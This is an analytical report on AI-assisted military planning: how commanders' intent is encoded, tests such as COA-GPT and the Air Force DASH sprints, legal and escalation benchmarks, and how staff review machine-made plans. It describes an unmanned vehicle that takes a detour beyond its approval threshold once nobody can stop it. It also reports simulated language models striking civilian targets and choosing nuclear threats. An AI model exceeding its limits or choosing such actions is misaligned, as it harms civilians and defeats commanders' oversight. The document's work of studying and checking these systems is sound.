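- A weight fixes how much one aim counts against another. Commanders rarely speak in numbers, so somebody on the staff has to supply them.
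- A prohibition rules something out. It survives best, provided the software can detect the thing it rules out.
- A threshold is a point at which the software must stop and ask, such as a delay of more than 5%.

An experiment with the board game Risk gives some idea of how much of a person's intent is lost when they describe it in prose. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) asked players to place their troops, rate six goals from −100 to 100, choose up to eight constraints, and describe their strategy in prose. Other people read the descriptions and tried to recover the ratings and constraints. On average they got 1.87 of the six goals and 4.28 of the eight constraints right, while a small model trained for the task got 2.76 and 5.53. The model sorted each rating into one of five bands, so random guessing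 would get about 1.2 goals right.

The participants were Risk players, not staff officers, and language models have improved enormously since then. But the writers had filled in the ratings just before they wrote the prose, which probably made the readers' task easier than it would be in practice. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that the same number on the scale also meant different things to different players. A better model cannot fully solve this, because it cannot recover a number that the writer never put into words.

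Recent models are similarly weak at inferring what they are not told. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and graded their mission analyses against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The models met 72% of the requirements about constraints and 66% of those about the higher mission and intent, but only 31% of those about the information a commander would need for later decisions. They met 58% of requirements when a single document stated the answer and 33% when they had to infer it.

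In a crisis set in Cuba, for example, the commander wanted to weaken the regime by protecting civilians. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities and called for publishing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. There are no human results for comparison, so a human staff might not do much better. Still, a commander should write down any limit that matters rather than count on the software to infer it.

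There is also some support for applying limits early. In *Constraints-of-Thought*, Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025) had language models turn strategies for the board game Risk into pairs, each with a reason in words and a constraint that a program could check. In a test on 100 examples, enforcing the constraints during the search for a plan, rather than filtering finished candidates, reduced the average distance from the player's own troop placement from 0.86 to 0.75 and the running time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. The gain over asking a good model directly was smaller. With GPT-5.2, the full method scored 0.54 and a direct request scored 0.58, where lower is better.

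Another approach is to imitate the commander. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* describes D6.1, an AI persona that the US Army's 2d Cavalry Regiment built to mirror its colonel's expectations and decision-making style. D6.1 could help a staff officer guess what the colonel will dislike in a draft. But it is a poor source of constraints, because it can produce a plausible preference that the colonel never held. Vakas, Prince and colleagues, who worked on a simulated commander in 2001, concluded that there are too many combinations of situation, doctrine and commander to model them all statistically.

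### A worked example

Suppose a brigade uses planning software to route unmanned ambulances, and the commander gives this intent:

"Move the twelve wounded at the aid station to the field hospital by 18:00, so that surgeons can operate tonight. Do not draw fire onto the townspeople on the way, even if the wounded arrive later."

The staff might enter it like this:

| The commander's words | What the staff enters | Kind of setting |
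|---|---|---|
| "Move the twelve wounded" | All twelve patients at the field hospital | Goal |
| "by 18:00" | If the predicted arrival is later, ask the commander | Threshold |
| "Do not draw fire onto the townspeople" | No vehicle within 500 metres of the town boundary | Prohibition |
| "even if the wounded arrive later" | No gain in time can override the prohibition | Prohibition |
| (nothing) | Speed counts for 60% of a route's score and concealment for 40% | Weight |

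The commander never mentioned the 60/40 weighting of speed over concealment, but the software needs weights to rank the routes. Suppose two routes satisfy the prohibitions. The river road scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for concealment, and the forest track scores 0.5 and 0.8. With the 60/40 weights, the river road wins by 0.66 to 0.62. With equal weights, the forest track wins by 0.65 to 0.60. A lieutenant who typed 60 instead of 50 has in effect chosen the route, and the commander sees only a recommendation to take the river road.

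The prohibition also fails to protect townspeople who leave the town. Shelling starts after lunch, and several hundred of them take shelter in a quarry beside the river road, two kilometres outside the town boundary. The software sends the ambulances past the quarry. This breaks no rule but defeats the purpose of the commander's second sentence, which was to protect the people, because the staff's prohibition covers only the town itself. A human driver who knew the intent would probably turn round on seeing the families. The staff could have foreseen the problem, since people often flee towns under fire.

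The obvious repair, banning vehicles within 500 metres of any place where recent imagery shows civilians, leaves the software with no possible plan, because the field hospital also treats civilians and every route to it breaks the rule. Alrashedy and colleagues found both kinds of error in the board game Risk. Some constraints misstated what the player wanted, and others were so strict that they removed good moves. Vague instructions also led to incomplete sets of constraints. The staff can exempt the hospital, but should test the new rule on a few other cases before relying on it.

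### Objections and the advocates' replies

No staff can foresee every case, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody can predict everything a machine will do. They would use constraints, joint training and testing to shape the range of decisions open to it. They would also have the machine repeat its mission and limits back to the commander, as a human subordinate does.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. The commander orders it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when told later. Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working well, but a critic could cite the same story as a failure, because the vehicle exceeded the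 limit once nobody could enforce it. Going ahead was sensible with a casualty on board but might be disastrous with a weapon. The staff should therefore decide, for every threshold, what the system does if nobody answers.

Critics also object that engineers and contractors end up making command decisions. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that both companies entered the orchestrator challenge. If an engineer at such a company decides how fast "quickly" is, they make a small tactical decision for every unit that uses the product.

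Annett and Giordano argue that command authority should cover the configuration of the software. They are right, but commanders then need the time and training to understand the settings they answer for. Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's use, so responsibility does not disappear. That is true, but if forty people contributed to the settings, it may be hard to establish who should have caught an error.

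It may also be impossible to tell which preference produced an option. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might think it has bonded with him. A planning tool with a similar quirk could favour one road for months, and the staff would probably explain this with a tactical reason.

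Advocates can reply that a written constraint is easier to inspect than a planner's hunch. In a study by Alrashedy and colleagues, 18 people rated a Risk-playing system on transparency, trust and how well it matched their strategy. The system followed their strategy in one condition, ignored it in another and worked against it in a third. The study tested whether people notice when software departs from their intent, but not whether they can trace a particular option to a particular setting.

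Better record-keeping would help with that. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a structured form for instructions to software agents that keeps unresolved points visible and requires someone to decide whether to ask, look something up or escalate. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft manoeuvres, the language model fills in only what the operator's command supports and leaves the rest blank. Under that rule, the ambulance weights would have appeared as an empty field, and someone would have asked the commander about them. The staff can also change one setting at a time and run the software again. If a small change reverses the recommendation, they should tell the commander.

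These replies are good reasons to set limits early, but not to drop approval at the end, because the person who approves the ambulance route may know about the quarry even if nobody did that morning.

### Before the software starts

The planning group should confirm four things with the commander before it lets the software produce options:

1. The restated intent. A staff officer reads back the settings in plain language, including every number the staff or the supplier added. The commander corrects them, and blank fields stay blank until someone with the authority fills them.
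2. The hard prohibitions. The group keeps these separate from the weights, so that no gain in speed can outweigh them, and the legal adviser checks them against the law and the rules of engagement. For each one, the group asks how the software would detect a breach. If the prohibitions leave no option, the software should report this and stop, and never relax one by itself.
3. The data. The group lists the sources the software will use, how old each may be, and which areas they do not cover. In the ambulance example, a town boundary from last year's map needed a fresh image beside it.
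4. Who may change a setting during the operation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of software agents, keeps the original intent unaltered, saves each revision as a new version and attaches the authority behind the request. A headquarters could adopt the same practice. The chief planner might adjust weights within a range the commander has set, while only the commander or a superior could lift a prohibition, and then only one within their own authority to lift. The supplier's engineers should change nothing without a named officer's agreement. After any change, the staff should rerun the options that depended on the old setting, because otherwise the commander may approve a plan built on a preference that no longer applies.

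## How people and software agents produce courses of action

Once the commander has confirmed the settings, the planning group can ask the software for courses of action. This work covers steps three to five of NATO's planning sequence, in which the staff drafts, tests and compares options. A human staff usually has time to draft only a few options, but software can draft hundreds in an hour, so the staff spends less time writing plans and more time looking for flaws in them.

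### COA-GPT, an early example

COA-GPT is a planning assistant that Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their paper, *COA-GPT*, includes the assistant's prompts, test scenario and scoring rules, which makes it much easier to examine than the tools headquarters use now. The scores are outdated because the language models date from 2023, but the procedure is still a good introduction.

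The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units must cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. COA-GPT handles this in five steps:

1. The developers give the language model standing instructions. These describe its role as a commander's assistant, summarise army doctrine on attack and defence in a few sentences, and allow two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit.
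2. The staff describes the mission. It supplies the objective, the coordinates of the bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. One version of the tool also accepts a map image.
3. The model drafts a plan with a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable in its costs and risks, suited to the mission, and different enough from the other options.
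4. A person looks at the plan on a map and types comments, and the model revises it.
5. After the person approves the plan, the software runs it in the game several times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

A real headquarters would need to run the simulation before approval, as NATO's sequence requires, so the commander can see how the plan performs. It should also treat the overview with caution, because the model that wrote the plan also wrote the reasons for thinking it feasible, and it can write equally fluent reasons for a bad plan.

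The game awards ten points for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It deducts ten for each friendly unit that is lost or retreats across a bridge. If the same number of units cross, a plan that loses ten units to destroy eleven therefore scores higher than a plan that loses none and destroys none, and many commanders would disagree with that ranking. The score also does not count harm to civilians.

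Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two comments on every plan to keep the comparison fair. One told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The other sent only the scouts to the northern bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. The model followed both comments, and the plans scored higher and varied less afterwards. This shows that the model could carry out precise instructions and that these instructions were good. The result is little evidence of how the model would handle a commander who says only that a plan feels too risky.

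The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version beat the earlier AI systems on average. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert, who controlled the units live with a mouse and keyboard. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods, perhaps because each unit kept its opening order for the whole battle.

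The test was also easier than war because the model had the location of every enemy unit, and the enemy mostly stayed in fixed defensive positions. The researchers asked COA-GPT for one plan at a time, so the experiment did not test whether it can offer a commander a real choice.

### Search, optimisation and what came next

Other planning software searches for a plan instead of writing one. The staff defines the possible moves, the limits and how to score a plan, all in a form the computer can use, and the program looks for the combination of moves with the highest score. There can be too many combinations to test them all. If each of the 16 friendly units in TigerClaw can take any of four bridges, there are about 4.3 billion ways to assign them, and simulating one battle per second for each would take 136 years.

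Search programs therefore take shortcuts. A program might start with one plan, move a single unit to another bridge, and keep the change if the score improves. This is fast, but the program can get stuck on an inferior plan. For example, one unit sent alone to the southern bridge might be destroyed, while eight sent together would win the battle. A program that moves one unit at a time may never reach the plan that sends all eight.

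A reinforcement learning program instead plays the scenario repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The best earlier system for TigerClaw needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, and would generally need more training for a new map or a different enemy. COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds and could take a new map in its prompt.

With search and optimisation, the staff can state exactly what the program maximised and which limits it enforced, but the program will give up anything the score leaves out if that raises the score. A language model can take account of purposes that nobody has turned into numbers, but it may plan a flight longer than the aircraft's fuel allows and still describe the plan as feasible.

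It therefore makes sense to have a language model draft a plan and a different kind of program check it. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents draft a plan together, a second module tests it against a simulated adversary, and a simulation supplies the figures. Mission success was 19.4% higher than with a language model that drafted in a single step, and the average cost of the operation was 41.7% lower. These results come from simulation, but they support the idea that a planning tool should not evaluate its own plans.

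Armed forces have also moved from research to procurement. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build Thunderforge. Drinkall (2025) describes it in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* as a system of language-model agents that drafts plans and orders and wargames the options, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such systems perform, because secrecy has kept public tests of complete systems scarce, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work on South Korean defence research, note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*.

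### Dividing the work between planners and agents

In COA-GPT, one person and one model take turns. A planning group has several people and will soon have several agents, so somebody has to decide who does what. From 2021 to 2024, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory studied this division of work in its Machine Speed Command and Control project. It dealt with operational-level planning, in which a headquarters turns strategic aims into military activities. Such planning is difficult for AI because the problems have no correct answer, so the researchers gave more weight to whether an agent's output was useful to planners than to whether it was accurate.

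They came up with 65 ideas for changing how planners work and, with the defence ministry, chose eight to develop. For each one, they specified which tasks people would do, which agents would do, and which both would share. In every design, planners lead and agents support them, and the agents must explain their output without overwhelming the planners with it. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues report tests of two of the resulting tools.

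The Stakeholder Mapper does the work of an analyst. When planners name an issue, the agent searches the documents for everyone with an interest in that issue, describes each interest, and shows the passages it relied on. The idea comes from a teaching diagram in which a pig is a pet to a child, a patient to a vet and income to a farmer. Each request took ten to fifteen minutes, during which the planners continued their own discussion.

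The other tool, Support to Operational Design, does part of a planner's job by proposing "decisive conditions", NATO's term for events or circumstances that would give the commander a marked advantage. It shows its sources and compares each proposal with guidelines written with help from experienced planners.

The researchers tested both tools in early 2024 on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. Two former military planners worked through the early stages of planning and called on the agents when they wanted help. A third agent, Tinman, was supposed to pass requests back and forth, but it was unfinished, so team members did some of its work.

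The Stakeholder Mapper found interested parties that the planners had overlooked, which prompted a lot of useful "what if" discussion. The planners were less impressed with the decisive conditions. They found some novel and helpful, but thought others were too deductive or belonged at a lower level of command. The agent that proposed these conditions was supposed to start from the critical vulnerabilities of the operation's "centre of gravity", which in this project meant the crux of the whole problem. There was too little text about these vulnerabilities, so it worked mainly from the desired end state. The planners then had to work out where its suggestions had come from, which used up some of the time the agent had saved.

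Turner and colleagues think the planners may have trusted the Stakeholder Mapper more because it did not imitate their reasoning. If so, a headquarters new to these tools should start by giving agents the document searches. Its planners should also begin with their own ideas and then consult the agent, as the planners in the study did. People who see the software's list first may find it hard to think of anything that isn't on it.

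The project concluded that planners and agents together did better than either would have done alone. The evidence is weak, as the researchers largely acknowledge. Both planners belonged to the research team, already knew the scenario well, and had helped produce some of the data the agents used. They worked without time pressure. The conclusion is based on observation and discussion rather than a measured comparison, and the researchers left the search for harmful effects to later work.

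### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are two-week events in Las Vegas where companies and a military team write planning software alongside the battle managers who test it. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each event in 2025 covered one function of battle management, and in May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions under the name MASH.

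| Event | Task | People alone | With software | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons and other capabilities to targets | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about eight seconds | Errors on par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
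| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No figures given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and courses of action while the rules change | No figures given | No figures given | No figures given |

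In DASH-1, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. The battle managers had already practised on the first scenario when they got the software, which may explain a little of the improvement, but hardly most of it.

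Reports differ on how much faster the software was than people in DASH-2. The figures in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and imply that the software produced 400 times as many options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two officers were presumably measuring different things, but the software was much faster on either measure.

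But some of its options would not have worked. General Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The developers had only two weeks to write the code.

According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with General Claude's account, because people make mistakes too. But at the same error rate, software that produces 30 times as many options produces 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff has time to check that many, so the software's ranking largely determines which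 options people see.

About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. A reviewer who compares options to find errors could easily miss such a fault, because it may affect every option.

The software also suggested capabilities that the battle managers would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacks the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The ability to suggest unfamiliar options is probably the best argument for the tools, but it also makes oversight harder, because someone who would never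 have thought of an option is poorly equipped to notice a mistake in it.

The tasks in DASH-3 included rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options that people produced. The organisers observed no hallucinations (invented facts).

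Ohlund himself listed many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most of them had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
- They worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.
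- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages so that its software could use them.
- None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.
- Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

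The simulation was limited, so people also had to add the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The DASH-2 software had gone wrong in handling weather. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' results or the number of options the Air Force scored.

These caveats weaken the comparison but don't invalidate it. In real wars, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and software that retains all 20 pages is useful then. But nobody will have spent days tidying the data. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the options as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That description seems a more sensible basis for planning than the headline figure.

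The 2026 experiments were more realistic, but less information about accuracy has been made public. In MASH, each simulation passed work through three tools from different companies. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team needed up to an hour for one tasking without the software and could complete five or six in that time with it. In July, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that data analysis was still under way.

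Errors can also accumulate when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Accuracy figures for single tools, such as those from 2025, are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole chain. The chain can also recommend actions the user has no authority to order. As Ohlund pointed out, an air battle manager has no authority over space or cyber operations, so an option that includes them needs another commander's approval.

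The latest DASH took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, which is a good test for planning software because an option can become forbidden after the software has drafted it. The article gives no figures on how often the tools kept up with the changes.

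### Legal and escalation risk

The Air Force mainly measured whether options would work. Several researchers have tested whether language models choose unlawful or needlessly aggressive options. They generally used off-the-shelf models in simulations, without the tuning and human review that a military tool should have, and those models are now several months to more than two years old. The rates they found may not apply to current tools, but the same failures are worth testing for.

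Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o (2024), Llama 3.1 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025) acting for the countries involved. All three models attacked civilian objects, and breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90, so the choice of supplier makes a real difference to legal risk.

The models' actions also became more harmful as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each action a simulated casualty value, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A headquarters that does a whole day's planning in one session should check whether its own tool shows the same trend.

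*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The study was published in March 2026, and its models are now at least nine months old. The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed to run on field equipment had violation rates of nearly 70%. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to fit such equipment or withheld information, and improved when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

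This is a concern for backup systems, because a unit that loses its connection to a large model may switch to a small one on a vehicle, probably when information is poor and time is short. Li and colleagues also scored separately whether a model named the relevant legal limits and whether it obeyed them. Reviewers should do the same, since a plan can include a correct paragraph on protecting hospitals and still endanger one.

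The largest test of how models handle escalation is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variants, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models, most of them from 2025, included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack.

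The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, usually as a threat. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, at 58%, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. A model that looks cautious on average can still be the most dangerous in rare cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This might reflect a reasonable view of North Korean strategy or just a stereotype, and the results don't show which.

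All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although the runs differed only in the order of the options. A commander who asks once cannot tell that another run might have given a different answer.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had language models lead opposing states through entire simulated nuclear crises. The models readily threatened nuclear use, used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and rarely reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents escalated its action beyond the one it had chosen. None of the models made even a symbolic concession when losing.

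Nobody is proposing to let planning software launch nuclear weapons, and critics can fairly object that a multiple-choice crisis differs greatly from a staff's daily work. People also escalate in wargames, although Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The absence of concessions is what matters for ordinary planning, because if a tool seldom suggests waiting or withdrawing, the commander may choose carefully among five options without noticing that they all use force.

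### Errors to expect, and what "viable" leaves out

Obviously absurd plans are not the main worry. A reviewer is more likely to meet a well-written option with something wrong in it, and should look in particular for these faults:

- A wrong detail inside a sound plan, like the unsuitable sensor in DASH-2. A specialist in that field will usually spot it sooner than a generalist.
- A mismatch between the summary and the orders. The commander reads the prose, but the units receive the coded tasks. Even the sample plan in COA-GPT's published prompt contains such a slip, because an aviation unit's order carries the identification number of an infantry unit.
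- A good score for the wrong thing. The reviewer should ask what the score omits and how the ranking would change if the staff added it.
- A missing option. The staff can ask the software for the plan that uses the least force, and for the best argument for doing nothing yet.
- A recommendation that changes when someone asks again. A few repeat runs cost almost nothing, and the commander should hear about it if they disagree.

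A commander should sometimes refuse an option even if it has none of these faults. In DASH-3, "viable and tactically valid" meant that an option could work and made tactical sense. Neither published account mentions a legal review of the options.

Suppose a staff asks for ways to delay enemy reinforcements until morning, and the software recommends destroying a bridge. The option is viable because the aircraft are in range, the weapon is powerful enough and the reinforcements have no other route. But the bridge also carries the water main for 40,000 people, which isn't on the software's map. The legal adviser has to help the commander judge whether cutting off that water would be excessive for one night's delay. Even if the attack is lawful, it may be unwise, because the next brigade needs to cross the bridge on Thursday.

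## Checking a machine-assisted plan before it is approved

A plan to destroy a bridge can pass every test of whether it would work without anyone noticing that the bridge carries a town's water main. A group of several people and several software agents is more likely to catch such problems if one named person is responsible for looking for them and has time to do so before the commander signs the plan.

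### Six checks in order

The procedure below is an illustration, not any country's doctrine. Suppose a fuel convoy must pass below a hill tonight, and the planning software recommends destroying a radio mast on the hill because enemy drone operators appear to use it.

1. Age and origin of the evidence. The intelligence officer opens the original sources, rather than the software's summary of them, and notes the date of each. The photograph of military trucks beside the mast is 19 days old. Two reports seem to confirm it, but both describe the same drone flight, so the plan rests on one old source. The officer asks for a new image.
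2. Assumptions. The chief planner lists what must be true for the plan to work, including any defaults in the software. Here, the enemy must have no other relay nearby, and the convoy must be unable to wait. Nobody has checked either.
3. Fit with the intent and the prohibitions. An operations officer who did not enter the settings compares the commander's own words with the tasks the units would receive. The legal adviser checks those tasks against the rules of engagement and confirms who may approve them. The commander wanted the fuel delivered without a fight on the hill, which is hard to square with an attack on the hill.
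4. Harm to civilians. A civil affairs officer, who deals with the local population and its services, finds out who else depends on the mast. Bode points out that decision-support systems tend to lack the context that explains how people behave, so this officer needs sources outside the system, such as the telephone company. The mast turns out to carry emergency calls for 30,000 people. The legal adviser then advises on whether the harm would be excessive.
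5. Options the software did not show. An officer who has not seen the software's list sketches alternatives from the mission alone, since, as Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns, decision-support tools can narrow the options people perceive. This officer suggests jamming the relay for forty minutes, taking another road, or sending the fuel tomorrow.
6. What would prove the plan wrong. An officer who had no part in the plan writes down a few observations that would reverse the recommendation, and who would see them first. If the new image shows no trucks, there is little reason left to attack the mast.

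Staff check the evidence first because an out-of-date photograph can make all the later work pointless. The chief of staff collects the results, and the people who raised objections present them to the commander themselves. If nobody could finish a check, the commander should hear why. In a small headquarters one person may have to do several checks, but whoever set up the software should not judge whether its plan fits the commander's intent.

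The group should also ask whether the commander needs to attack a lawful target at all. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes because they couldn't get to them all. As an illustration, he compares a human process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that produces fifty a day. With a list that long, a staff can cause enormous destruction without breaking any rule. He and Yuval Shany have suggested a stricter proportionality test for software-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that a stricter test could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. A commander can get some of the benefit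 without any new law by requiring a reason for each attack beyond the target being lawful.

Reviewers may be unable to follow the reasoning behind some machine-assisted plans. An essay for War on the Rocks describes commanders who become the agents of an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Reviewers can still do most of their work without understanding such a plan's reasoning. For example, they can find out that a photograph is old, that a mast carries emergency calls, or that an order breaks a prohibition. But they will struggle to say what would prove the plan wrong. If nobody can, the commander should probably restrict the plan to steps that the force can reverse, even though this means rejecting some plans that would have worked.

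Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. The operator who can stop the strike at the last moment may have only seconds, so it is safer to make these checks during planning, when the planning group can usually ask for another photograph.

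### How long a proper review takes

In DASH-2, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, and people took about 16 minutes to produce three. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each option, staff using the software would take about 50 minutes to produce and review its ten options, while staff working without it would finish their three in about 31 minutes.

Each of the software's options still takes less work, about five minutes in total against a little over ten for a human-made one. The staff can also review only the software's top three in 15 minutes, but then nobody looks at the other seven. Five minutes is also very little time for all six checks. If the staff spent ten minutes reviewing each option, the total would be 100 minutes for the software's options and 46 for the human-made ones.

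Long target lists need far more time. If each target takes ten minutes to review, a list of a thousand takes about 167 hours. To finish in a day, the headquarters needs seven people reviewing round the clock, which means 21 trained reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At the early pace of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, each day's review takes about 57 hours, or about seven people each working a full shift without a break. An armed force that can hit 340 targets a day can surely find seven reviewers, or even twenty, so if it says there was no time to check, the shortage was the result of its own staffing decisions.

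If 2% of the thousand entries are out of date and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 16 of the 20 errors and miss four. At the same assumed rates, they would miss 52 errors across the 13,000 targets of the war's first 38 days. If reviewers spend only two minutes on each entry and catch half the errors, checking the thousand entries takes 33 hours and they miss ten errors.

Apart from the DASH-2 and Iran figures, all the rates here are assumptions that a headquarters should replace with its own. It should also count false alarms. If reviewers wrongly question 5% of the 980 sound entries, they raise 49 unnecessary queries along with the 16 justified ones, so about three in four queries are unnecessary. After a few days of this, a commander may start to dismiss queries, including justified ones.

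### Experiments on automation bias

The assumed 80% depends on how people behave after a machine has given an answer. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, when a reviewer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a reviewer misses something because the machine raised no alert. People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

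Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 civilians in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight grey images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

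When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. When it agreed with them, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

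Military participants have done better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All had some university education and were aged 25 or under, except for a few slightly older cadets. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. A human analyst or an AI, described as either well tested or still in testing, then offered a recommendation, and the person could change their answer.

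In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all cases and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to be misled, but they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

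Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may be the reason, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The model adjusts for that gap, but it cannot adjust for every difference between cadets surveyed in 2025 and members of the public surveyed in 2022. The cadets were also about 22 years old and under no real pressure, so a colonel ten days into a war may behave differently.

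The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, but that figure is probably much too high. The number of cases matches the number of easy rounds with any AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which may matter more in planning.

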